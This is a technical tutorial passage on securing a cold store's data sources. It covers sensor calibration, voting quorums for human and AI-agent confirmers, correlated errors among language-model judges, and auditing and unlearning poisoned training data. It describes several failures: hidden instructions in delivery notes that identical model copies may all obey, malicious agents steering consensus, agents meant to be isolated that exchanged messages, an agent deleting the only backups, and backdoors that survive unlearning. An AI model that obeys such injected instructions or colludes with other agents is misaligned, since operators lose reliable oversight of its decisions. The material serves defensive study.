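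Validators may also interpret alarms. When two sensors disagree, somebody has to choose which to adjust, and a dishonest validator can adjust the accurate one. CUSUM resets to zero after each alarm, so a sensor with a 1σ bias will set it off about every ten readings. If the validator dismisses each alarm as false, the bias stays. The operator should therefore count dismissed alarms by sensor and by validator.

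### Rotation, reference instruments and separate duties

Rotation limits how many sensors depend on one person and makes that person's bias easier to measure. Suppose five technicians calibrate five sensors each, and one of them adds 0.2 °C to every reading. Sensors differ by about 0.3 °C depending on where they hang, so comparing that technician's five with the other 20 has a standard error of 0.15 °C, and a gap of 0.2 °C could easily be chance. If an honest colleague then recalibrates the same five and the other 20 are left alone, the five drop by 0.2 °C relative to the rest. No sensor has moved, so differences in position don't affect this comparison. With 100 readings before and 100 after, the standard error of the drop is about 0.035 °C, which is small enough to detect the bias clearly.

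The assignments should be random and mix locations, or a technician could keep control of the door zone. After each calibration, the operator should restart any average or CUSUM for that sensor so that it doesn't mix different technicians' work. Rotation doesn't help with a bias that all the technicians share, such as one from using the same handheld thermometer.

An independent reference can reveal a bias that sensors share. A well-stirred mixture of ice and pure water is very close to 0 °C, so any technician can use one to check a thermometer's offset. An ice bath won't reveal an error of scale. A sensor that is exact at 0 °C but reads 2% high will be 0.08 °C out at 4 °C, so technicians should also check it at a second temperature, near the one that matters. The operator can also hang a few sealed thermometers, calibrated by an outside laboratory, beside randomly chosen sensors. If the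 reference is accurate to 0.05 °C and the operator averages 100 readings from the neighbouring sensor, a bias of 0.2 °C is almost three standard errors. The technicians shouldn't be able to adjust the sealed thermometers or know in advance where they will hang.

Separating duties means that no one person can calibrate a sensor, approve it and dismiss its alarms. Suppose five technicians validate 25 sensors, and two of the technicians are dishonest. If one randomly chosen technician approves each sensor, the dishonest pair will control about ten sensors. If two randomly chosen technicians must approve each one, the pair will control only about two or three, because they make up one of the ten possible pairings. Both technicians have to measure the sensor separately, so the second can't just sign the first one's form.

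The same rule can make wrongful rejections easier. If either technician can block a sensor, 70% of the random pairs contain someone who might do so dishonestly. Removing a sensor should therefore also require two people to agree, with a third measurement if they don't. The system should keep the rejected readings and every past calibration setting, so that an auditor can recalculate the hall's temperature without the rejection or adjustment.

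The people who service the sensors should also be different from those who service the compressors. Urbina and colleagues warn that an attacker who controls all the sensors and all the equipment that acts on the plant can drive the plant into any state while keeping the residuals at zero. If different people service the compressors, the compressors' energy use gives a rough independent check on the temperature. When it is 20 °C outside, a hall at 4.3 °C lets in about 2% less heat than one at the reported 4.0 °C, so the check can catch that error only if the operator can predict the cooling load to within 2%.

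## Securing confirmations by people and AI agents

The cold store's five confirmers vote yes or no on whether each delivery was sound. Votes need different treatment from temperatures because there is no middle value between yes and no. If one sensor reads 20 °C too high, a robust rule can ignore it and return a value close to the other readings. But a false "yes" looks the same as an honest one, and the outcome of a vote can't be only slightly wrong.

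A confirmer either passes or rejects a delivery, so a small bias shows only as a changed error rate. An honest confirmer might pass 10% of bad deliveries and a slightly corrupt one 20%, and no single vote would reveal the difference. The operator therefore needs to know how often each confirmer passes bad deliveries and how often they reject good ones.

### Five votes on a bad delivery

Suppose that each honest confirmer passes a bad delivery 10% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that the majority decides. A bad delivery gets through if at least three of the five make a mistake, and the chance of that is

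10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

or about 0.9%. If one confirmer always approves, only two of the other four have to make a mistake. The chance rises to 1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³, or 5.2%. If two always approve, a single mistake among the other three is enough, and 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, of bad deliveries get through.

In a majority vote among five confirmers, three honest ones can outvote two corrupt ones only if none of the three makes a mistake.

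Slight leniency in every confirmer can do as much harm as one fully corrupt confirmer. If all five pass 20% of bad deliveries instead of 10%, the share passed by a majority rises from 0.9% to 5.8%. If only one becomes that lenient, the share rises to 1.3%. A manager could make the whole team more lenient without bribing anybody, by pressing them to clear the loading bay before the end of a shift.

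### Mistakes that honest confirmers share

Errors are rarely independent. If a supplier stacks sound crates around the outside of a pallet and mouldy ones in the middle, all five confirmers may miss the mould. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, use a beta-binomial model for shared errors among AI judges, and it works equally well for people. Each delivery has its own chance of fooling a confirmer, which is low for most deliveries and high for a few. The chance varies between deliveries according to a beta distribution with the parameters

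α = e × s, β = (1 − e) × s, where s = 1/ρ − 1

Here e is the average error rate and ρ is the correlation between two confirmers' errors. When ρ = 0 the errors are independent, and when ρ = 1 the honest confirmers are always right or wrong together. The table gives the share of bad deliveries that a majority of five confirmers approves when e is 10%.

| Correlation between honest errors | All five honest | One always approves | Two always approve |
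|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 5.2% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 4.8% | 9.5% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 8.4% | 11% | 17% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A correlation of 0.2 between honest confirmers' mistakes does almost as much harm as one corrupt confirmer among independent ones. The values in the last column fall as correlation rises because, with two corrupt votes, a single honest mistake is enough to produce a wrong result, and correlated mistakes fall on fewer deliveries.

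Adding confirmers helps less than it seems to. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the average of n correlated votes as

p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where p is the chance that one vote is correct. Independent votes would have a variance of p(1 − p)/n, so n correlated votes carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For five confirmers and ρ = 0.5, that is 1.7 effective votes. The number can never exceed 1/ρ, so even a hundred such confirmers would count as only about two.

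Confirmers who look at the same photograph all miss whatever it doesn't show. The operator can lower ρ by giving them different evidence. For example, one might open crates from the middle of the pallet while another checks the lorry's temperature record.

### Choosing a quorum

The *quorum* is the number of approvals a delivery needs. A higher quorum passes fewer bad deliveries but blocks more good ones. The next table assumes that honest confirmers also reject good deliveries 10% of the time and that all their errors are independent.

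| Approvals needed | Bad passed, all honest | Bad passed, two always approve | Good blocked, all honest | Good blocked, one always rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 27% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 2.8% | 8.1% | 34% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 41% | 100% |

Requiring unanimity gives every confirmer a veto, so a rival supplier would need to bribe only one of them to stop all deliveries. If f of n confirmers are corrupt, the quorum must be at least f + 1 so that at least one honest confirmer has to approve, and at most n − f so that the corrupt ones can't block everything. With five confirmers, the quorum can be two, three or four if one is corrupt, but must be three if two are corrupt.

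Suppose 20 out of 1,000 deliveries are bad and two of the five confirmers always approve. Raising the quorum from three to four stops about five more bad deliveries and blocks about 26 more good ones, which may be worthwhile if a bad delivery can spoil a hall. If all five confirmers are honest, the same change stops almost no additional bad deliveries and blocks about 71 more good ones.

An option that takes fewer resources is to send every delivery with exactly three approvals to an additional inspector chosen at random. If all confirmers are honest, 7.3% of good deliveries go to the inspector and the vote rejects 0.9% outright. If two confirmers always approve, 24% of bad deliveries go to the inspector and 2.8% pass without inspection.

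Strict quorums are less effective when confirmers tend to make the same errors. With five honest confirmers and an error correlation of ρ = 0.5, requiring four confirmations lets through 5.1% of bad deliveries, compared with 0.05% if errors were independent. Requiring all five still lets through 2.4%.

The rule must also cover ties and missing votes. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in its own voting protocol. Eight honest AI agents voted five to three that the evidence for a claim was insufficient. Two corrupt agents then voted that the evidence supported the claim, which tied the vote at five each, and the published tie-break rule chose "support". The protocol certified the result as valid. The remedy was to require a lead of at least one vote, which reduced the share of rounds that reached a decision by at most two percentage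 points.

If all five confirmers vote, requiring four approvals has the same effect as letting two rejections block a delivery. But if a confirmer stays silent, the silence works as a rejection under the first rule and as an approval under the second. The second rule therefore gives a corrupt confirmer a reason to stop honest colleagues' messages from arriving.

### AI agents that approve too readily

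AI agents can also provide confirmations, for instance by checking photographs and delivery papers. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested how well 14 language models could judge feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Human experts had labelled part of the feedback as valid or invalid. Most models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

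This weakness didn't show in the overall accuracy because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a confirmer who approved everything would have been right more than 92% of the time. The tests used models from 2025 and earlier. Newer models may be stricter, but an operator can find out only by measuring the two error rates separately.

A majority vote makes such leniency worse. If five independent confirmers each miss 75% of bad deliveries, the majority passes 90% of them. In the study, a majority of the 14 models caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When Jain and colleagues let any four models veto an item, the panel caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback, but they needed human labels to find that four was the best number.

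### Why copies of one model are not independent

Running the same model five times and counting the answers as five votes adds little, because repeated runs average out the random variation in its answers but not the bias. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports this pattern in small models making rough numerical estimates. On any one question, the random variation in two answers from the same model was essentially uncorrelated. But across questions, the errors in two such answers had a correlation of about 0.9, because the model tended to miss each question in the same direction on every run.

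Yang and colleagues found the same when models chose the better of two answers. Errors in repeated votes correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for one family of models on one test, and at 0.66 to 0.71 for another family. Going from one vote to five raised the weakest model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. At a correlation of 0.95, five repeated votes are equivalent to about 1.04 independent votes.

Using different models helps, but less than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The nine models' votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared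 with 99.99% under independence. More sophisticated weighting of the votes, including Dawid and Skene's method for estimating labelers' errors, recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

A panel can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. When several models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

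Buying AI models from several leading suppliers is a weak guarantee that their errors will be independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies. Each model judged 91% to 93% of one set of comparisons correctly, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found instead that models from the same developer shared more. Both studies found that accurate models tend to share more of their errors.

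Mixing strong and weak models gave more independent votes. Six leading models provided 1.9 effective votes, and adding five smaller open models raised this to 3.8. But the three strongest models alone had a more accurate majority on that test, at 93.3% against the mixed panel's 91.5%. On a second, harder test, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number of votes measures lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority will be. The operator should use it to judge how much weight to give an agreement, and choose the panel by testing it on deliveries whose condition is known.

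Correlation matters more under attack. If a supplier hides instructions to an AI reader in a delivery note, five copies of one model may all obey them, so they count as five towards f. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) list hidden instructions among the threats to their system, in which AI validators approve or reject changes that other AI agents propose to cloud computing systems. The validators come from different model families and have different jobs, such as security auditor or database administrator, and validators in some jobs can veto a change. Riskier changes need stronger approval.

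On 500 test scenarios, the share of unsafe changes that got through fell from 18.5% with one validator to 0.3% with the panel. The safety results exclude ambiguous scenarios, which resemble the borderline cases a dishonest supplier would aim for, so the cold store should expect a smaller improvement.

Different models can still influence one another if they can communicate. Operators have to check whether they can, because METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages.

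### When agents have to agree among themselves

The confirmers described so far each send a vote to a central system, but some operators let agents discuss a question until they agree. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested this with a game in *Can AI Agents Agree?* Each honest agent started with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round, all agents announced a number with a short justification and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds of them voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agents succeeded if all the honest ones held the same number and one of them had started with it. They had no stake in which number won.

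Even with no corrupt agents, only 41.6% of 600 games succeeded. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its games and the smaller one in 15.8%. Telling the larger model's agents that some of the others might be malicious lowered their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Larger groups also did worse.

The researchers then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones running Qwen3-14B and ran 25 games for each number of Byzantine agents. The agents succeeded less often, usually because they ran out of time and seldom because they stopped on a corrupted value. The stopping rule partly explains the timeouts, because with four Byzantine agents out of 12, all eight honest agents have to vote to stop if the other four never do.

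The experiment with Byzantine agents is limited evidence against steering. Those agents were instructed to prevent agreement, not to promote a particular number, and they had to send everyone the same message. The experiment didn't test an agent trying to make the group settle slightly too high, which would behave differently. An attacker can also benefit when the group fails to agree. If the cold store automatically accepts a delivery when its agents haven't decided within an hour, a supplier can get bad fruit accepted just by prolonging their disagreement.

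Classical filtering, in which a program removes the f highest and f lowest numbers before each agent sees the rest, makes agreement much easier. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with 15 honest agents that used a small Llama model. For that many honest agents, the 3f + 1 limit allows up to seven corrupt ones. With only two corrupt agents and no filter, the honest agents agreed in one of ten games at the standard setting. With the filter, they agreed in all ten. Planning for six corrupt agents when there were four or fewer also worked every time.

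However, these corrupt agents pushed towards the ends of the range, where the filter removes values automatically. Anand and Pappas point out that a subtler attacker could evade the filter by submitting values inside the honest range, just as five sensors that read slightly warm get past a trimmed mean.

### Filtering answers instead of numbers

Most questions for AI agents don't have answers that a program can sort from lowest to highest. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, adapt the classical filter by sorting answers according to how convincing the receiving agent finds them. Their method, Self-Anchored Consensus, works like this:

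1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1 for correctness.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours in the network and scores the answers that they send back.
3. It drops up to f of the lowest-scoring answers, but only ones that scored below its own.
4. It writes a new answer based on what remains, or keeps its old one, and the process repeats.

The method requires that no agent has more than f unreliable neighbours, whether malicious or merely weak. The network must also have enough connections that, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with f + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. Under these conditions, the network stays connected after the filtering, and every answer that an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. This resembles the trimmed mean's guarantee that every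 value it keeps lies within the honest range. The method doesn't ensure that the agents agree or are right, and a wrong but convincing answer can survive.

The researchers compared their method with an earlier one that relies on each agent's stated confidence. Most tests ran for six rounds with seven agents: four strong, two weak but honest, and one malicious agent that gave poor answers and claimed complete confidence. The test with GPT-5.6 Sol used four strong agents and three malicious ones. The filter was set to f = 3 in every test. The table shows the strong agents' accuracy on mathematics problems before and after the discussion, with every agent connected to every other.

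| Problems | Strong model | Trusting stated confidence | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems | GPT-4o mini | 81% to 50% | 81% to 78% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 68% to 47% | 68% to 72% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% to 0% | 74% to 67% |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% to 10% | 100% to 93% |

These figures are strong evidence against letting confirmers set the weight of their own votes, but weaker evidence for discussion. In the last test, the four honest agents had solved every problem before they talked to anyone, so a simple majority of the seven first answers would have been right every time. Skipping the discussion would therefore have prevented all the harm it caused, whereas filtering prevented most of it.

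Lee and colleagues tested only one kind of malicious behaviour and groups of at most nine agents. They also note that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and throw them out. That risk is probably greater for deliveries than for mathematics, since an agent can check a calculation but not whether a crate it hasn't seen contains mould. If all the honest agents run the same model, they will share its mistakes when they score one another.

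### Why classical protocols fit AI agents poorly

Classical protocols usually coordinate copies of one program. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which a command and the current state fully determine the next state and the reply. Honest copies therefore give identical replies, and the protocol can count matching messages. But two honest AI agents may word the same verdict differently or disagree on a close call, so a mismatch doesn't show that either is faulty.

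Xu and colleagues turned each agent's explanation into a vector and used a filter that accepted explanations within 0.65 radians of a central one. The honest explanations varied so much that a tenth of them were more than 0.99 radians from the centre of the honest group. The filter accepted about 90% of the subtler corrupted explanations, which kept the majority's verdict but distorted the reasoning. Honest variation hid them, as it hid the small shifts that Baruch and colleagues studied. A stricter output format reduced the variation among honest explanations about 20-fold without changing how far the corrupted ones deviated, so a filter could then tell them apart.

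AI agents also change their answers. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) points out that in a classical protocol, a value is final once a majority has accepted it. But if three AI agents answer 17, 17 and 13, one of the two that answered 17 may switch to 13 after reading the third agent's reasoning. The switch may correct a mistake or spread one, and someone who controls when the counting stops can stop it before or after the switch, depending on which result they prefer.

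Even a perfect protocol guarantees only that every machine carries out the same decision. In an example from He and Yu, an agent decides to delete a database's only usable backups because it has misread a folder's name. A classical protocol would carry out the deletion on every copy.

The cold store can avoid most of these problems by keeping the agents' judgement separate from the counting. Each agent examines the delivery and fills in a short multiple-choice form with questions such as whether the seals were intact and whether the fruit was sound. It submits the form before it can see any other agent's answers, and an ordinary program locks the first votes and applies the quorum. If the agents discuss the delivery afterwards, the system stores any changed votes separately, so that a person can see which agents changed their votes and what they had read beforehand.

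## Auditing sources and responding to a suspected bias

An audit checks each source against ground-truth items, because comparing sources with one another can't expose an error they all share, such as one from the labelers' lenient manual or a technician's faulty thermometer. To establish the ground truth, an inspector can cut a pear open, hang a reference thermometer beside a sensor, or unpack a whole pallet.

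Such checks cost money, and small biases need a lot of them, so the operator should work out the number before starting.

### How many checks a small bias requires

Let σ be the usual size of a source's honest error on one item, and δ the bias that the audit must detect. The auditor averages the source's errors over n items, which leaves a standard error of σ/√n, and flags the source if the average passes a threshold. Two requirements determine n:

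1. An honest source should pass the threshold only 1% of the time. With normal noise, this puts the threshold z_α = 2.33 standard errors above zero.
2. A source with bias δ should pass it 90% of the time, a share known as the test's power. This puts δ another z_β = 1.28 standard errors above the threshold.

Together they give δ = (z_α + z_β)σ/√n, and therefore

n = (z_α + z_β)²σ²/δ²

For a bias of 0.1σ, n is 3.61² × 100, or about 1,300 checks. Halving the bias quadruples the number. This calculation tests for bias in one direction only. Testing for a 0.1σ bias in either direction, with the overall false-positive rate still at 1%, takes about 1,490 checks.

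For yes-or-no work, the noise depends on the error rate itself. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the same normal approximation for this case. If the error rate rises from p₀ to p₁, the number of checks is

n = (z_α√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β√(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

It takes about 810 checks to detect that a labeler who used to accept 5% of bruised pears now accepts 8%. All 810 must be of photographs showing bruised pears, because accepting a sound pear is never an error. If one photograph in five shows a bruised pear, a plain random sample would need about 4,050 photographs to include that many.

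| Bias to detect | Checks for one source | Checks for each of 50 sources, with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 1,300 | 2,300 |
| 0.2σ | 330 | 580 |
| 0.5σ | 52 | 93 |
| Error rate up from 5% to 8% | 810 | 1,390 |
| Error rate up from 10% to 20% | 150 | 250 |

How long an audit takes depends on the kind of source. A sensor that reports every five minutes produces 1,300 readings in four and a half days, and the operator can check them all against a good reference thermometer. A labeler who marks 200 photographs a week, one in ten of them a check on a bruised pear, needs about 40 weeks to reach 810 checks. Confirmers are the hardest to audit. If 2% of deliveries are bad, it takes about 7,500 deliveries to get the 150 bad ones needed to notice that a confirmer's error rate has doubled from 10%. The operator can speed this up by preparing bad pallets and sending them through the loading bay.

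Ordinary practice in paid labeling falls far short of these numbers. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of control questions should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, or 100 for a worker who provides 10,000. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) suggests between a few tens and a hundred. With 100 checks, the smallest bias an audit can reliably detect is about 0.36σ, or a rise in the error rate from 5% to about 15%. Such an audit can find inattentive workers but will usually miss a slight bias.

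### Fifty tests at once

An audit that tests 50 honest labelers at the 1% significance level wrongly flags one of them every two rounds on average, or six a year if rounds are monthly.

A flag deserves more trust when bias is common. If five of the 50 labelers are biased, a round yields about 4.5 correct flags and 0.45 false ones, so 91% of flags are correct. But if a biased labeler turns up in only one round out of ten, the average round yields 0.09 correct flags and 0.5 false ones, so only about 15% of flags are correct, even though the test is just as accurate.

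The simplest correction for multiple tests divides the 1% false-alarm rate by the number of sources. Each labeler then has a false-alarm rate of 0.02%, z_α rises to 3.54, and a false flag occurs in about one round in 100. This requires 1,390 checks per labeler, or 69,500 in all.

Testing in two stages takes fewer checks. The auditor first tests everyone at a 5% false-alarm rate and 95% power, which takes about 720 checks each and flags 2.5 honest labelers on average. Everyone flagged then grades about 1,170 fresh items for a second test with a 0.4% false-alarm rate. Overall, the rate of false flags is again one in 100 rounds and the power is 90%, but the total falls to about 39,000 checks. This works only if nobody acts on a first-stage flag.

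These figures also assume that the auditor looks at the results only once, after a set number of checks. An auditor who looks every week and stops at the first bad result will flag far more than 1% of honest people. The CUSUM alarm used on the sensors is better for continuous monitoring.

### Pooling sources that share something

A bias that all the labelers share takes the fewest ground-truth checks to find. If all 50 share a bias of 0.1σ, the auditor can pool their results, and 1,300 checks are enough for the whole workforce, or 26 per labeler.

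Pooling also works for any group that one failure could corrupt together. If 17 labelers take their answers from one AI tool and the tool has a bias of 0.1σ, pooling detects it with 1,300 checks in total, or about 77 per person, compared with 22,100 for testing all 17 separately. This advantage shrinks quickly if only some of the labelers are biased. With five biased labelers, the group's average moves by only 0.03σ and the pooled test needs about 15,000 checks. With one, it needs about 376,000. Pooling m sources takes fewer checks than testing them separately when more than √m of them share the bias, which for this group means at least five.

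The auditor can sort the same results by person, employer, shift and tool, and so doesn't have to choose one grouping in advance. Each extra grouping adds tests, though, and the auditor has to include them in the correction for multiple comparisons.

Members of a group should grade different photographs, because if the tool tends to fail on particular pears, 17 labelers who grade the same pear will largely repeat one error. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 77 shared photographs provide about as much information as 145 independent checks, instead of 1,300. A bias in the pooled results also doesn't prove that the tool caused it. If honest labelers' long-run averages differ by 0.2σ, the average of any 17 of them will be off by about 0.05σ by chance.

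### Choosing the items

The auditor should draw items at random from all the work under audit, because neighbouring items tend to share the same light, grower or time of day. ASM International, a society for materials engineers, published a simulation in which a test used 63 consecutive measurement sites from a random starting point instead of 63 random ones. The test wrongly flagged unshifted samples about half the time in one comparison and three quarters of the time in another, and it became worse at detecting real shifts.

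Labelers should not be able to tell a check from ordinary work. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that if a large batch contains only a few control questions, workers can work together to identify them and take extra care over those alone. Giving the same 720 photographs to all 50 labelers therefore saves expert work but is risky. The survey also describes having experts verify a selection of answers after the workers have given them. Workers cannot recognise these checks because the auditor picks them afterwards, but each check then needs its own expert verdict.

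*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* gives two criteria for good control questions. Their answers should be certain, and they should have the same format and distribution as the rest of the work. It is hard to meet both when checking for a slight bias, because a labeler who wants to favour a grower does it on the doubtful pears, while items with certain answers tend to be easy. Auditors can resolve this by including doubtful pears and settling their answers with better evidence, since a bruise that is doubtful in a photograph is usually obvious once the inspector cuts the fruit.

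Checks are most useful where an error would change a decision or where somebody has a motive to cause one. One example is the labeler who accepts 10% of most growers' bruised pears but all of a favoured grower's. If that grower supplies 2% of the bruised pears, only about 16 of 810 random checks would involve their pears. Checking five bruised pears from each grower would be enough to reveal the bias, since an honest labeler would accept all five from a given grower only once in 100,000 times. With 20 growers, that takes 100 checks per labeler, and false flags would still be rare. The auditor should choose pears at random within each grower's group, and weight the groups by their real shares when estimating an overall error rate.

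Favouritism can also be tested without ground truth. *Measuring Social Biases of Crowd Workers using Counterfactual Queries* (2020) criticises the usual surveys of workers' prejudices for being separate from the job and making people aware that they are being evaluated. A counterfactual query is part of the job. The labeler sees the same photograph twice, some weeks apart, with a different grower's name on the crate. Any consistent difference in the grades is due to the name, as in the name-swapping test for trained models. The method can't detect a labeler who is equally lenient towards everyone.

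Finally, the inspector who determines the correct labels must come from outside the group under audit, because one who learned from the same lenient manual will agree with the labelers and find no bias. The inspector must also be very accurate. If one in 30 of the pears that the inspector calls bruised is sound, an honest labeler with a 5% error rate will appear to have an error rate of 8%, and the audit will flag that labeler for the inspector's mistakes.

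### Confirming a bias and containing it

Once an audit flags a source, the operator should first save the records, including old copies of the model, before automatic deletion removes them. The operator should then test the source again on fresh items with a different inspector. The results that raised the suspicion don't count as confirmation, because the most extreme of 50 results is usually extreme partly by luck. The operator also has to rule out ordinary explanations, such as a yellowish screen or an unusually difficult share of the photographs.

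Whether a change is gradual or abrupt is poor evidence of its cause. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and other US, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, advises that slow, gradual changes more likely indicate data drift (natural change in a system's inputs), while abrupt, dramatic changes more likely indicate an attack. That rule may be reasonable for ordinary intrusions, but a group that adds a small, constant bias is trying to avoid abrupt changes, and an operator who relied on the rule would attribute the bias to drift.

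Once a bias is confirmed, the operator limits the source's weight. If five of the 50 labelers add half a grade to every score, halving their weight cuts the shift in the mean from 0.05 to about 0.026 of a grade, and dropping them removes it. If a single report can do a lot of damage, as a delivery confirmer's can, the operator should impose a temporary limit when the source is first flagged. A second person can confirm the same deliveries in the meantime. The limit is easy to reverse and doesn't harm an innocent confirmer, provided it doesn't affect their pay.

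### Recomputing past decisions

The operator then replays the decisions that used the source's reports, once without those reports and once with the estimated bias subtracted, and lists the decisions that change. A bias of 0.1 in every crate's score changes 1% to 5% of outcomes, so someone would have to review 100 to 500 crates out of 10,000. The cold store can reinspect the crates still in the building and correct its payments to growers for the others.

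The replay should also cover anything the operator calculated from the source's reports, such as other labelers' offsets, because a biased labeler makes honest colleagues look biased in the opposite direction.

None of this is possible if later edits have overwritten the original reports. NSA and its partners recommend a signed, append-only record of every change to the data, in which whoever revises an entry signs the revision. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the operator should abort the run and audit the whole database. The signatures also let the operator find every grade that one person submitted.

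### Whether to retrain

Deleting a labeler's grades from the database doesn't remove their effect on a model already trained on them. The sure way to remove it is to retrain the model without those grades. *Machine unlearning* methods take less computation than retraining, and adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions. They gave each method a list of every poisoned example and up to a tenth of the computation used in the original training. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR10 photographs after an attack that used 1,250 poisoned images, 2.5% of the data, to worsen the model's overall performance.

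| Repair | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Further training on the clean images | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which pushes the model away from its old answers on the poisoned images | 84.2% |
| Retraining only the last layers | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent, which runs training backwards on the poisoned images | 10% |
| Retraining from scratch without the poisoned images | 89.2% |

Further training on clean data repaired most of this damage, but it typically failed against poison aimed at particular test images, even though general accuracy stayed high. No method removed every kind of poison. *MUBox* (2025) also found that success varied a lot with the type of attack and its setting.

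Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler models. Poisoned examples move a model much further than the same number of random clean ones, so undoing the change takes more steps. The poisoned examples also move the model at right angles to the directions clean examples push it, so training on clean data does little to bring it back.

Retraining has its own weakness, because the operator has to find the poison first. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes an experiment in which 500 poisoned images, 1% of the training data, planted a backdoor. Retraining without the identified images brought no improvement until the researchers had identified at least 80% of them. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) also starts from the problem of partly identified poison, and *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) still describes existing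 methods as degrading rapidly when less than 80% is identified.

The result for wrong labels was more encouraging and is closer to the case of a biased labeler. When the researchers swapped the labels on half of the cats and dogs, the benefit of retraining grew steadily as they identified more of the swapped labels. If the cold store has five biased labelers and an audit has a 90% chance of catching each one, it will catch all five only 59% of the time but at least four 92% of the time. Retraining without those four labelers' examples should remove most of an ordinary bias. If the five planted a backdoor together, however, the fifth labeler's examples might be enough to keep it working.

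One unlearning method, SSD, weakens the parameters that matter most to the known bad examples. It removed the backdoor after the researchers had identified only 10% of the poison, but it lowered ordinary accuracy on CIFAR10 by almost nine percentage points and did not correct the model's confusion of cats and dogs. SSD probably removed the backdoor but not the confusion because a backdoor depends on a few parameters, while a general confusion is spread over many. An untriggered bias is probably spread out too. Schoepf and Foster's improved version of SSD reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

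In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) report much better results for poison that needs no trigger. They fine-tuned models to summarise documents after altering some of the training summaries to flip the sentiment, insert abuse, change a fact or introduce a social bias. Their defence ranks examples by influence, searches the top fifth for signs of those four problems, and applies gradient ascent to whatever it finds. On average it removed the bad behaviour in 85.3% of cases, and in 78% to 82% when the attacker knew about the defence. It used between a sixth and a quarter of the resources needed for full retraining.

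These results contradict the earlier failures less than they seem to. Thota and Nilizadeh counted a case as repaired when the model no longer showed the specific fault, which they checked with the same kinds of classifier that had found the poison. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared each repaired model with a retrained one. The search also relies on individual summaries looking wrong, such as a negative summary of a positive article, and a pear graded half a point too high wouldn't stand out in that way.

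A repaired model can pass the usual tests and still be dangerous. In *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Haider, Nadeem and Rahman (2026) poisoned models that control car chargers and solar panels on a simulated power grid, causing the models to break physical limits in 34.2% of test cases. After gradient ascent and further training, the models passed the standard tests for forgetting the poison but still broke the limits in 18.7% of cases. Retraining from a copy saved before the attack cut this to 2.8%, and full retraining cut it to 0.9%. The researchers' own method, which penalises violations of physical laws during the repair, reached 1.4% without needing an old copy.

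Haider and colleagues warn that an old copy may have expired by the time anyone discovers an attack. For the cold store, an audit that needs 40 weeks to detect a slight bias is little use if backups last only 30 days. The company should keep copies of its models and training data for longer than its slowest audit takes.

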